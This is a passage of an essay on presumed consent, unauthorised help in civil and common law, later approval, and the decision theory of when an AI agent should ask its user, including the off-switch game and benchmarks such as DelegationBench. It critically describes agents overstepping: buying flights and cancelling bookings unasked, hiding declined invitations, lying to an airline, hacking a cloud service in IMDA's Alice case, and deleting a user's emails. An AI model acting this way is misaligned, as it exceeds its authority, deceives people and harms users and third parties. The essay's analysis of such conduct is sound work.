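Simons would treat the two cases differently. He discusses a draft American Law Institute rule under which presumed consent protects someone only if they have no reason to believe the other person would have refused and also have a justification for acting without actual consent. Without the second condition, he explains, people could interfere with others based on "a generally reliable predictive judgment" even when they could easily have asked. For example, a nurse could treat patients according to what patients typically want instead of asking them. Simons calls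 actual consent the gold standard and thinks the law should require it whenever feasible.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, was stricter. He accepted presumed consent only if the evidence is overwhelming, there is no time to ask, and the act averts a serious loss rather than just securing a benefit. His example is pushing a man out of the path of a truck. The third condition looks too demanding for trivial acts, since it would rule out covering the sleeping camper, but it makes more sense as the stakes rise. An agent that can't reach its user may reasonably hold a room for her, but it shouldn't use her absence to make an investment she would probably like.

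The agent must also not be the reason Nadia couldn't be asked. If it knew about the burst pipe two hours before take-off and waited until she was in the air, her flight doesn't excuse its failure to ask. Enoch thinks sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way for an unconscious patient, but Nadia is only unreachable for an afternoon and will be able to decide again as soon as she lands. If the agent has to act before then, it should prefer the option that leaves the most for her to decide.

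Predictions about users in general are an even weaker defence. Simons imagines an amusement park that advertises a quiet trip down a lazy river and then sends customers through a haunted house. Some enjoy it more because of the surprise, but many would find it quite objectionable, and he thinks the park should be liable because it could have told them beforehand. A developer who switches on an unannounced feature because most users will be pleased is in a similar position, even if the developer knows the exact percentage.

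### Being wrong and not being asked

The harm done by an agent that predicts its user's decisions depends on which ones it gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose an agent predicts what its user would say about 200 decisions and acts on its predictions without asking. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, it will make about 10 errors. If they all concern brands of washing powder, the user may never notice, but if one of them is the sale of her car, it may matter more than the other 199 decisions together. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because people are hardest to predict when they do something unusual.

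Now suppose that her general consent covers 150 of the 200 decisions, and that she had kept the other 50 for herself. The agent made those 50 too. It probably got about 47 or 48 of them right, but it did not consult her about any of the 50.

Better predictions help only with the first complaint. If accuracy rises to 99.5 per cent, the agent will make about one error instead of ten, but it will still have taken 50 decisions that were hers, as it would even with perfect accuracy. Asking her about those 50 would remove the second complaint completely, even if the agent were bad at predicting, but it would not reduce errors among the other 150.

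Someone could reply that with a perfect predictor the second complaint is empty, since she gets exactly what she would have chosen. This depends on whether sovereignty matters apart from non-alienation, which Enoch leaves open. If it matters only because the two usually go together, a perfect predictor would take away much of its point. The salt example suggests otherwise, because his complaint against his daughter doesn't depend on any deep commitment. In practice, people also often find out what they want by having to decide, and being asked can lead a user to think of something that changes her answer. A predictor may therefore correctly guess her offhand answer but miss the one she would have given after thinking it over.

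Prediction is still useful when the user is available. An agent that expects her to choose the aisle seat can propose it and save her the trouble of comparing seats. The agent uses hypothetical consent as evidence about what to offer her, and she makes the choice.

### Predicting what patients would want

Medicine has the clearest need for such predictions, because many patients cannot be asked. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue feeding her artificially.

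In many countries the family is supposed to make a "substituted judgment", choosing as the patient would. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a counterfactual question, about what the patient would have decided, and a normative claim, that we should act on the answer. A prediction can help only with the counterfactual question. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that doctors could simply choose a treatment if it were clearly best, but that many of these decisions depend on how the patient would weigh different risks and benefits.

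According to Earp and colleagues, when it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated, relatives identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than chance, and many find the task distressing. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces its history back to 2007. Researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical treatments and correlate the answers with characteristics such as age, gender and religion. The predictor would then estimate what someone like S would want.

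Critics replied that this shows what people like S want, which may have nothing to do with her own values. The personalised predictor is meant to answer this objection. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, propose further training a language model on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. It would predict which treatments she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she would be. This brings the predictor closer to Estlund's attitude-based kind of hypothetical consent.

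As far as they knew when they wrote, nobody had built or tested such a system. Their indirect evidence was that language models could predict people's film ratings and survey answers, and they concede that it is "no small leap" from there to decisions about life and death.

One objection is that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences, and so cannot respect her autonomy. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports what his wife told him last month, nobody asks whether he fully understands why she wanted it. The reply is partly fair, but the husband is repeating something his wife said, whereas the model may be inferring something she never considered. A husband who is also guessing would be a better comparison.

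The philosopher Jakob Mainz raises another objection, which resembles the case of the borrowed book. He argues that people have preferences about how others predict their preferences. A patient might accept the treatment the model recommends and still hate the idea of a model reading her old posts to find it. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude particular sources or decline the predictor altogether. They also report that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning how often relatives don't know what patients want. So we shouldn't assume most people would prefer a relative's guess to a computer's.

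There are also practical objections. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that current proposals neglect the clinical setting, the timing of a decision and the patient's relationships, using intensive care for brain injuries as its example. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, though it adds that this is a problem for human predictors too. Language models can also sound confident when they have little evidence. The title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states a further objection to personalised predictors, usually abbreviated as "P4s". Such a dilemma could arise because if S's emails discuss artificial feeding, her family can read them, and if they don't, it is unclear what the model could learn from them.

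The tests so far are early. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which describes itself as the first proof of concept for a predictor using machine learning, tested the population-based idea by evaluating several techniques on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. Sim, Quek and colleagues came closer to testing the personalised version in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025). They asked 15 people in four workshops to train a prototype agent to act as their proxy in planning future care, and report 86.7 per cent agreement with it, which they found surprising. The sample is very small, and people may be inclined to agree with a plausible account of themselves. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues used simulated scenarios to study whether language models can take a patient's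 values into account.

None of these studies checked a prediction against what an incapacitated patient would really have chosen, and Earp and colleagues point out that no study could. The nearest substitute is to ask healthy people about hypothetical illnesses, but their answers may not match what they would choose when ill. An AI agent's predictions about its user are much easier to test, because she can usually say whether they are right. But whenever she can, the agent could also have asked her first. An agent with access to years of her email and purchases may already have much of the data that the personalised predictor would need, but the medical argument for using such data without asking depends on the patient being unable to answer.

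Even in medicine, Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be voluntary whenever possible. They would ask people in advance whether to use it, which information to include and how much weight to give it against the family's view. A patient who answers these questions has consented to the method, even though she hasn't chosen a treatment, and to that extent her doctors are respecting her sovereignty as well as her values. If she never answered them, the doctors could rely on her relatives' consent, use only public information, use the predictor anyway, or do without it. Earp and colleagues do not choose between these options, except to say that early uses should follow existing legal and ethical standards.

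## Help without a mandate and approval afterwards

When the unconscious patient recovers, the hospital will probably send her a bill. She never agreed to pay, and it isn't obvious that she owes money just because she would have agreed to the transfusion. Legal systems differ on when unrequested help creates a debt and what the helper owes in return. They also have rules for cases where someone approves of the help afterwards.

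### A Roman institution

Roman lawyers developed *negotiorum gestio*, the law on managing another person's affairs without a mandate (instructions or other authority). Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another’s Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, traces it to social duties among close associates and between masters and their clients. In a typical case, a man repaired an absent friend's dilapidated house or brought a lawsuit for him. It did not cover rescuing people from danger. At first only the absent friend, the principal, had a claim. He could demand whatever the helper had gained, and damages if the helper had managed things badly. The helper's claim for expenses came later.

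From the eighteenth century, emergencies gradually became the model case. Lawyers began to explain the institution as an imaginary contract, based on the helper's intention and the principal's presumed consent. Some economists now similarly say that the two would have made a contract if reaching each other had not been so difficult. Jansen notes that these explanations limit the institution to preventing harm, because nobody has to tolerate interference that is merely useful. Shiffrin draws nearly the same line between preventing harm and giving a pure benefit.

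### What the helper must do and may claim

The German Civil Code's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* (sections 677 to 687) requires the helper to act in the principal's interests, taking into account her real or presumed will. He must notify her as soon as he can and wait for her decision, unless waiting is dangerous. If taking on the task matched both her interests and her will, he can claim his expenses. If it didn't, she only has to return what she gained from it, unless she approves.

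Section 678 is stricter. A helper who should have realised that the intervention went against the principal's real or presumed will must pay for the damage, even if he was not otherwise at fault. Suppose a neighbour has an absent woman's old oak cut down because it shades her vegetables, although she has told the whole street that she loves it. He owes her for the oak even if the tree surgeon did the job well. A helper who tries to avert a danger to the principal is liable only for intent and gross negligence. The principal's objections do not count if the helper performs a duty of hers that could not wait and that serves the public interest, or pays maintenance that she owes by law.

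*Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law* (Study Group on a European Civil Code and Acquis Group, 2009), better known as the Draft Common Frame of Reference, is a model code written by legal scholars and has no legal force. Its Book V applies when a helper acts "with the predominant intention of benefiting another" and either the helper has a reasonable ground for acting or the person helped approves without harmful delay.

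Under article V.–1:101, a helper has no reasonable ground for acting if he knows, or should know, that the principal would not want the intervention, or if he had a reasonable opportunity to discover her wishes and did not do so. For example, a neighbour who could easily have phoned the owner about her leaking roof, but had it mended without finding out what she wanted, lacks a reasonable ground even if she would have agreed.

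A helper who has started must take reasonable care, follow the principal's wishes as far as he can reasonably tell, and seek her consent to further steps where possible. He may not stop without good reason, and afterwards he must report to her and hand over anything he obtained. The Draft entitles him to his reasonable expenses, plus the usual fee if the help is part of his profession. The right to a fee is controversial. French and Scots law recognise no such claim under this institution, according to Jansen, and French and German judges have become more cautious about payment because of unwanted medical services and people who search for missing heirs unasked.

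### The mown lawn

Suppose a man goes on holiday, and his neighbour mows his lawn and sends him a bill. Under the common law of England and the United States, the man generally owes nothing. The neighbour is an officious intermeddler, someone who interferes in another person's affairs without a request or a duty and then wants payment. The main exception is emergency medical care. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient can usually charge a reasonable fee, because courts accept that the doctor could presume the patient wanted treatment. Lawyers call the patient's duty to pay a quasi-contract, an obligation the law imposes without any agreement.

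The common-law rule protects people's control over their own money. Without it, someone could mow a stranger's lawn unasked and then demand payment. But the rule also means that a neighbour who pays for an urgent roof repair may never be repaid, so he may decide not to help. The civil-law rule removes much of that risk, which benefits absent owners as well as their neighbours. It also requires a helper who begins to tell the owner, take care and account for what he did, which protects her in ways that refusing to pay cannot.

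The two approaches differ less over the lawn. The neighbour would probably lose under the Draft too, since he could have sent a message before he started.

### A traveller asleep at the airport

Suppose Nadia is flying home from Lisbon through Frankfurt. Late in the evening the airline cancels her second flight, gives her a hotel room and books her on a flight at six the next evening. She has asked her AI agent only to watch her flights and tell her about changes. At two in the morning, while she sleeps, it finds the last seat on another airline's 9.40 flight. It buys the seat with her card for €180 and cancels the evening booking. How would the civil-law rules treat a human assistant who did the same?

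The rules apply only if the assistant had no authority for what it did. Nadia had asked only for monitoring. If she had said "get me home as soon as you can", the question would be how far her instruction went.

The assistant must also not have passed up a reasonable chance to find out what she wanted. If her phone was on beside the bed, he had that chance, even though he would have had to call at two in the morning. If the phone was off and the seat would be gone by breakfast, he probably didn't.

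An AI agent complicates this condition because it may be able to search years of her email. It might learn that she always takes the earliest flight home, or that she has told her sister how much she would enjoy a free day in Frankfurt. The Draft refers to discovering the principal's wishes, which is sometimes possible without asking her. An agent that searched her messages carefully could argue that it met this condition. German law would still require it to wait for her decision.

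Whether the assistant had to wait depends on what Nadia stood to lose if he did. Losing the last seat would have been a real but small loss, and if the airline would have held it free until seven, he should have asked for that. Cancelling the evening flight was not urgent, so even if he had a good case for buying the seat, he should have left the old booking alone until Nadia woke up.

The purchase must also match her interests and her presumed will. Arriving eight hours earlier is worth €180 to some people and not to others, so what most travellers would pay doesn't establish what she would want. Reasonable care includes checking whether her suitcase, which the first airline still has, can travel with her. The lower standard of care for averting danger hardly applies when she is asleep in a hotel. If he had cancelled the evening flight first and the payment for the new seat had then failed,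 he could not simply have given up.

The Draft lets a helper make contracts in the principal's name if this can reasonably be expected to benefit her, so the second airline might well have a contract with Nadia. But a one-sided act, such as a cancellation, has no effect if the recipient promptly rejects it.

The rule on expenses fits the AI agent worst. A human helper would often pay the €180 himself and get it back only if the purchase suited Nadia. The risk of losing his money gives him a reason to ring her first. But the agent has already used her card, so Nadia must try to recover the money if the purchase was a mistake.

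### Conditions that need a person

Some of these rules depend on what the helper wanted or believed. The Draft's "predominant intention" requires us to weigh one motive against another, and it is doubtful that an AI agent has motives. The German Civil Code excludes someone who manages another person's business believing it to be his own, and denies expenses to a helper who did not intend to claim them. We can check the other conditions from the agent's log, which will show whether it sent a message, what the fare was and how long the seat would have stayed available.

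Section 682 limits the liability of helpers who lack the capacity to make contracts. It concerns people such as children, so it does not cover an AI agent, which is not a legal person.

Jansen explains that in most European systems, the helper's claim for expenses depends on whether he was right to intervene, but the principal's claims against him don't depend on his having a good motive. She needs more protection against a selfish intervener than against a friend. Jansen criticises the model rules drafted by scholars because they start from justified interventions, which he thinks leaves people poorly protected against unjustified ones.

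The unequal version is more useful for AI agents. Software has no expenses of its own to reclaim, so nothing is lost if it can't count as benevolent. Nadia needs the duties to notify her, wait, take care and report, and a developer can design an agent to fulfil them whether or not it intends anything.

### Ratification

If a representative makes a contract in someone's name without actual or apparent authority, the contract does not bind that person unless she approves it afterwards, which is called ratification. Kleinschmidt (2012), in *Authority of Agents*, explains that legal systems throughout Europe allow ratification and that it takes effect from when the contract was made. If Nadia's assistant bought the ticket in her name at two o'clock and she ratifies the purchase at seven, the law treats it as authorised from two. Under the German code, approval also gives a helper a claim for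 expenses that he might otherwise lack.

Ratification gives the principal a chance to speculate. Suppose an assistant without authority orders a painting in his employer's name. She can keep the seller waiting for a week, then approve the purchase if the painting has risen in value or refuse it if the value has fallen. Many legal systems therefore let the seller set a reasonable deadline, and treat silence after that deadline as a refusal. By that standard, a user who ignores her agent's nightly summary has not ratified anything in it. Ratification also generally does not affect outsiders' rights, so Bird could not have made the gym cancellation binding on the stranger by approving it.

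The principal must also know what she is approving. Under the American Restatement of Agency, a ratification does not bind a person who did not know material facts and did not realize she was missing them. If Nadia reads "You're on the 9.40" and says yes, without knowing that her evening booking is gone, her approval may not bind her. If she knows she has not heard the whole story and approves anyway, she takes the risk of whatever she was not told.

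Ratification settles who is bound, which airlines and sellers need to know, but it doesn't show that the assistant was right to act when he did.

### Whether approval can justify what was done

Rosemary Carter argued that a person's later consent can justify earlier paternalism towards that person. The idea is attractive because, once someone has dropped her complaint, it is hard to see who else could raise it for her. But philosophers disagree about whether consent can ever justify an act that has already happened. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) cites Husak as doubting that it can and Chwang as arguing that it can.

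The main difficulty is that the agent had to decide at two in the morning, when Nadia had approved nothing. Suppose two agents do the same thing on the same evidence for two very similar travellers, one of whom wakes up in a bad mood and objects. If later approval justified the act, only one agent would have acted permissibly, and neither could have known which. It seems better to say that Nadia's approval removes her complaint without justifying the act. We often let people off for things they should not have done. If a friend reads your diary and you don't mind, that doesn't mean the friend was entitled to read it.

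A defender can appeal instead to approval that the agent could predict. Gerald Dworkin makes a similar appeal for parents in a passage that Howard quotes, where he describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of the restrictions. But he offers this as a limit on what parents may do, and children often can't yet judge for themselves. An adult usually can, so the agent has much less need to rely on a prediction of her approval.

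### Why being glad later can mislead

People often make their own decisions by predicting what they will be glad they did. In Harman (2009), *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. This looks like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a baby can also predict that she would love the child and be glad to have had him, and hardly anyone would conclude that she should have a baby at that age.

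Her later gladness would not be a mistake. It would be reasonable, and it need not rest on any false belief. Harman therefore looks for the principle behind the reasoning and calls it Reflection for Desires. It applies if a person reasonably believes two things:

1. She will reasonably prefer in future that something be true.
2. She will not be in a worse position then to know the facts or to evaluate them.

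According to the principle, she should then prefer it now.

Harman argues that the principle is false, even if a similar one holds for beliefs. Beliefs should match the truth, which stays the same, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change with the people we love. At thirty, the mother reasonably doesn't wish she had waited, because she loves her son, even if she admits that her life would have gone better if she had. At fourteen she doesn't yet have that reason, because she has no son to love.

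The girl would also love a child born later, so she would be glad either way. Harman argues that this does not fully explain the trouble, because it would make both choices look reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen is not. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice does not help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping. She would be passionately glad of a fifth child and only mildly glad to have been prudent, yet she should not have another.

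Harman concludes that if one will be glad to have done something, that is usually good evidence that one should do it, but that other facts can defeat this evidence. In the example of the paper, working on it is the better choice, which explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. The evidence is unreliable when the gladness would be unreasonable or would come from misleading information, love for a particular person, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

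Harman's most disputed example concerns parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. Harman thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear; Howard does not. But the case of the girl is enough to refute the principle. Howard is also more suspicious than Harman of this kind of reasoning. If you could either work on a paper or catch up with an old friend, you might be glad whichever you did, so predicting that you would be glad of one is little help until you have considered the other.

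### Approval that the act produced

Howard is mainly interested in people who use "you'll be glad I did it" to justify what they do to someone else. Her most striking case comes from the writer A. J. Liebling. An old clown of the Fratellini family said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically, and he seemed quite content with this. Even if the father could have predicted his son's approval, breaking the boy's legs would still have been wrong.

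The philosopher John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient abandon a philosophical belief, and who expects her to endorse the treatment afterwards. He thought her endorsement irrelevant because the treatment may be the only explanation for it. Howard thinks Rawls goes too far, since piano lessons also help create the taste that later leads a child to approve of them. Howard asks instead whether the person has reasons of her own for approving, and what she would have thought if things had gone the other way. The clown's approval is also suspect because the injury left him fewer options, and he may have come to prefer what was still open to him, as people often do.

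An AI agent can influence its user in less dramatic ways. Suppose an agent decides that a student needs free evenings before her exams, and declines her old friends' invitations without telling her. A year later she has good marks and new friends from the library, and says she is glad. But she might have been just as glad of her old friends if the agent had left the invitations alone, so her approval is little evidence that it chose well. She may also have stopped missing them because they no longer invite her. By contrast, a morning flight is unlikely to change what Nadia values, so her approval at breakfast is fairly good evidence that the agent understood what she wanted.

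### Thanks given in ignorance

Harman also describes an expedition that will convince the explorer that she has made an important discovery when she hasn't. She would come home glad, but knowing this beforehand gives her no reason to go. Users of AI agents can easily be in the explorer's position, because they see the result but often not how the agent got it. Suppose Nadia's seat cost only €180 because the agent told the airline that she was travelling to a funeral. The agent's message gives only the time and the price, so when she thanks it, she is approving of an early flight at a good price, not of the lie.

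Even if Nadia knows all the facts, she might be happy with the result and still object to how it came about. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can accept the money without thinking that the gamble was justified. Similarly, Nadia may board the 9.40 because her evening seat has gone, so her boarding isn't evidence that she wanted the agent to decide for her. If the app asks for a rating when she lands, her answer will mostly reflect whether she liked the flight. It would be more informative to tell her everything the agent did and ask whether it should do the same next time.

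## When asking first is worth the interruption

If Nadia's agent had woken her at two in the morning to ask about the €180 seat, she would have lost some sleep. Whether asking is worth the interruption depends on how likely she is to say no and how much she would lose if the agent went ahead and was wrong. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, offers a fairly simple way to weigh the interruption against that risk.

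### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described the choice in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and guessed whether she wanted to arrange a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment.

The program first estimated the probability *p* that she wanted the help, having learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It then compared the expected utility (EU) of each option, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. For acting, this is

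EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Suppose that if the user wants an appointment, acting is worth 1 to her, asking 0.8 and doing nothing 0.2. If she doesn't want one, acting is worth 0, asking 0.7 and doing nothing 1. If p is the probability that she wants one, the expected value is p for acting, 0.7 + 0.1p for asking, and 1 − 0.8p for doing nothing. The program should do nothing if p is below one third, ask if p is between one third and about 0.78, and act if p is higher.

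These thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in something else. If an unwanted act counted as −9 instead of 0, the probability that the user wanted the act would have to reach 98 per cent before the program acted without asking. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds themselves, which is a kind of general consent.

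How disruptive a question is also depends on its timing. Horvitz found that people reading long messages wanted more time before LookOut offered help, so the program waited longer. When it couldn't determine which day a message meant, it showed the whole week in the calendar and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent that can't determine which hotel its user would like can draw up a shortlist, which is useful whatever she prefers and doesn't commit her to any of them.

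### What a question is worth

Horvitz's model takes the value of asking as given. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explain where that value comes from. They imagine a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but doesn't know whether the plan is good for her. If she judges correctly, the robot never does better by acting without waiting for her decision, because she stops the plan only when it would be bad for her.

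The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that could ask its user. Let U be the plan's value to her compared with doing nothing, and let E stand for the average over everything that might be true, weighted by probability. An agent that decides alone gets max(E[U], 0), since it drops any plan that looks bad on average. If it asks a user who judges correctly, the good plans go ahead and the bad ones don't, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The original game has no cost of asking. If we add one and call it c, the gain from asking is

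E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) − c

Suppose an agent could move its user to a better hotel. With probability 0.9 the move is worth +10 to her, but with probability 0.1 she had an important reason for her first choice, and the move is worth −50. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the agent asks first, she will refuse in the bad case, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, minus the burden of the interruption, c. Asking is therefore better if c is below 5. If the move were worth only −5 in the bad case, acting without asking would have an expected value of 8.5, and asking would be better only if c were below 0.5.

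| Loss if the plan is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Asking pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 9 − c | 0.5 |
| 50 | 4 | 9 − c | 5 |
| 200 | −11 | 9 − c | 9 |

The agent is equally confident in every row, so it can't decide whether to ask from its confidence alone. In the first two rows, the value of asking is the loss it prevents. In the last row, the agent shouldn't act on its own, and asking is valuable because it would otherwise have to drop a plan that is probably good.

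The formula also shows that a question is pointless when the same act is best under every preference the user might have. Her answer can't change what the agent should do, so asking only incurs c. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this its rule for when an agent should act. The agent should ask when each possible preference can be satisfied but no single act satisfies them all. When nothing can satisfy the request as it stands, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the user's constraints, because asking what she prefers won't help.

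### Users who answer badly

If the user approves a fraction e of bad plans, asking about the plan with a possible loss of 50 is worth 9 − 5e − c, and the gain over acting falls to 5(1 − e) − c. In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action approved 40 per cent of those that went beyond the task. If users approved bad plans that often, the gain would be 3 − c. This is only an illustration, because going beyond the task isn't the same as harming the user. Users also refuse good plans, and refusing one in ten of them would reduce the gain by another 0.9.

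Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They work out a more general result for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Leaving out the cost of asking, the gain is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan of value U go ahead, and π′ is its slope, which measures how closely her decisions follow the plan's value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. If she answers at random, the slope is zero, so the agent gains nothing by asking her, however uncertain it is.

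Assuming a fixed error rate is too simple, though, because people who see many prompts read them less carefully. Suppose an agent adds twenty minor questions to its user's day, each with a benefit of 0.5 and a burden of 0.3. Taken separately, they bring a total gain of 4. But if they raise her error rate from 10 to 50 per cent on three serious questions of the kind in the table's middle row, she loses 6, for a net loss of 2.

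The game also assumes that the human knows what the plan is worth. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), nature fixes the plan's value and only the human observes it. With AI agents, the person and the agent usually each know part of what determines that value, as Nadia and her agent did in the Lisbon case, so a question is less useful if it leaves out what the agent knows.

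An agent can also misjudge its own uncertainty. If the agent in the hotel example thinks the chance of a bad result is 1 per cent when it is really 10, it will value the question at 0.5 instead of 5 and will usually skip it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that people will find it hard to correct an overconfident agent, and that an agent with too little confidence will be of little use.

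### What the formula leaves out

U measures the plan's value to the user, so it excludes losses to third parties. A designer should probably subtract those losses from U. The agent would then drop more plans, but the user still couldn't consent for anyone else.

The formula also doesn't account for irreversibility unless someone includes it in the estimated loss. Suppose the user can undo the hotel change for a fee of 2. Then she loses 2 from a bad plan instead of 50, acting at once is worth 8.8, and asking first is better only if c is below 0.2. So an agent can often reasonably take a reversible step and report it. But the loss stays at 2 only if she learns of the step while she can still undo it.

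The formula also leaves out what people lose by not having the last word, even if the agent chooses as they would have. One could add a bonus to the value of asking, but a high enough c would always outweigh it. This seems wrong for decisions the user has expressly kept for herself. If she has said "ask me before you buy anything", she has already decided that purchases are worth an interruption, and the agent isn't entitled to reconsider whether they are.

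### The class that opens at midnight

In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, based on discussions in a working group it had convened of more than twenty members of the country's legal community. The paper includes an invented case that tests this reasoning well. Alice uses an AI agent as a personal assistant. With each new task, she tells it to ask permission before anything sensitive or high-impact unless she has explicitly said otherwise. She then tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight.

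The agent needs Alice's details, which are in a document on a cloud company's servers, but the service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks in. The hack causes the company more downtime and financial loss, and it exposes other customers' documents, which leads to identity theft. According to the agent's recorded reasoning, it regarded the hack as high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice, but it thought that she was asleep and couldn't be reached, and that the class might soon be full.

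The agent was right that Alice might lose her place if it waited until morning to ask. That risk rules out asking, but the agent must still choose between acting and doing nothing. Suppose, as in the last row of the table, that the hack had a 90% chance of getting Alice a class worth 10 to her and a 10% chance of causing legal trouble worth −200 to her. Acting is then worth −11, so the agent should have let her miss the class.

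The agent may also have overestimated how hard it would be to ask. IMDA describes the agent predicting that Alice is out of reach, but doesn't mention an attempt to wake her. Sending a notification would have taken very little effort, and the agent could have kept trying the document in case the service came back.

Alice's instruction makes the case even clearer. She had allowed an exception for explicit orders to the contrary, but not for times when she was asleep. A rule that an agent must ask before drastic acts is most useful when the user isn't watching.

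Even if Alice had been awake, she couldn't have approved the hack on behalf of the other people it harmed. The agent needed to tell her that the document was unavailable and that it had no proper way to enrol her.

The same urgency could justify a smaller step. Suppose the gym let anyone hold a place with just an email address and release it for free before noon. If Alice had already allowed the agent to use her address, it could hold the place overnight and tell her in the morning. This would help her nearly as much as the hack, with almost no risk. IMDA's group discussed varying oversight in a similar way, with monitoring for routine, low-risk tasks and human authorisation for more significant decisions.

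### What developers ask of their agents

The major developers' general rules follow similar reasoning. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, requires an agent to stay within a scope that it shares with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. The agent should also limit side effects and tell the user about them.

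In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as finding another way to ask the question, or making clear, reversible choices and continuing to work in the meantime. It also wants Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions, because pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before one.

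These rules cover the right considerations, but the model still has to judge how serious a side effect is or how likely the user is to object. Models do much better when someone has already made that judgement. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave three models written policies that settled whether to act or ask. Each model chose correctly at least 97 per cent of the time, averaged over cases where it should act and cases where it should ask, and the few errors were all unnecessary questions. However, the cases were short and invented, and real users seldom give instructions that settle so much.

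A developer could also tell buyers how often a model asks. IMDA's group lists this "human confirmation rate" among the things a developer might reasonably disclose.

### Saying one would ask, and asking

Until recently, the main complaint about language models was that they guessed when they should have asked. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on questions that lacked crucial information. The average score for asking a clarifying question was 24.2 per cent, and twelve of the older models scored below 10 per cent. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62 and 81 per cent.

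Sturgeon and colleagues also gave the models important life decisions, such as whether to quit a job, from users who said they would act on the answer. The average score for leaving the decision to the user was 39.2 per cent. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. These tests measured what chatbots wrote, and other language models scored the replies, so the results are weak evidence of what an agent would do with a payment card. However, research on tool use has found similar behaviour. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

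*DelegationBench* compares models' answers about when to ask with their behavior. It contains 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs that differ in one respect. In one pair, the user asks for a tidy downloads folder, and the agent can either move a generated thumbnail to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Pochampally first showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether to go ahead, then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question.

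Every model asked less often when it had to do the task itself. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. The reason is unclear, because the two settings differed in several ways. In the tasks, the models had to come up with the action themselves, and nobody had mentioned permission. But people normally use agents this way, so a developer who tests a model only by asking whether it would check first may greatly overestimate how often it does.

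When judging, all the models were less willing to act if the consequences were permanent, by between 17 and 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Some of the pairs accidentally differed in more than one way, so the exact sizes of these effects are doubtful.

Asking also helps little if the answer doesn't settle the matter. Pochampally replied to the agents' questions with a plain "yes". The agents went ahead in 117 of 120 cases after simple requests for permission, but only a third of the time after questions about timing, presumably because "yes" doesn't answer "now or tomorrow?"

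### How often agents overstep

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and develops them into 286 tasks. In one example, a user called Emily asks which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She loses nothing important, so a test that checked only for harm would not flag what the agent did.

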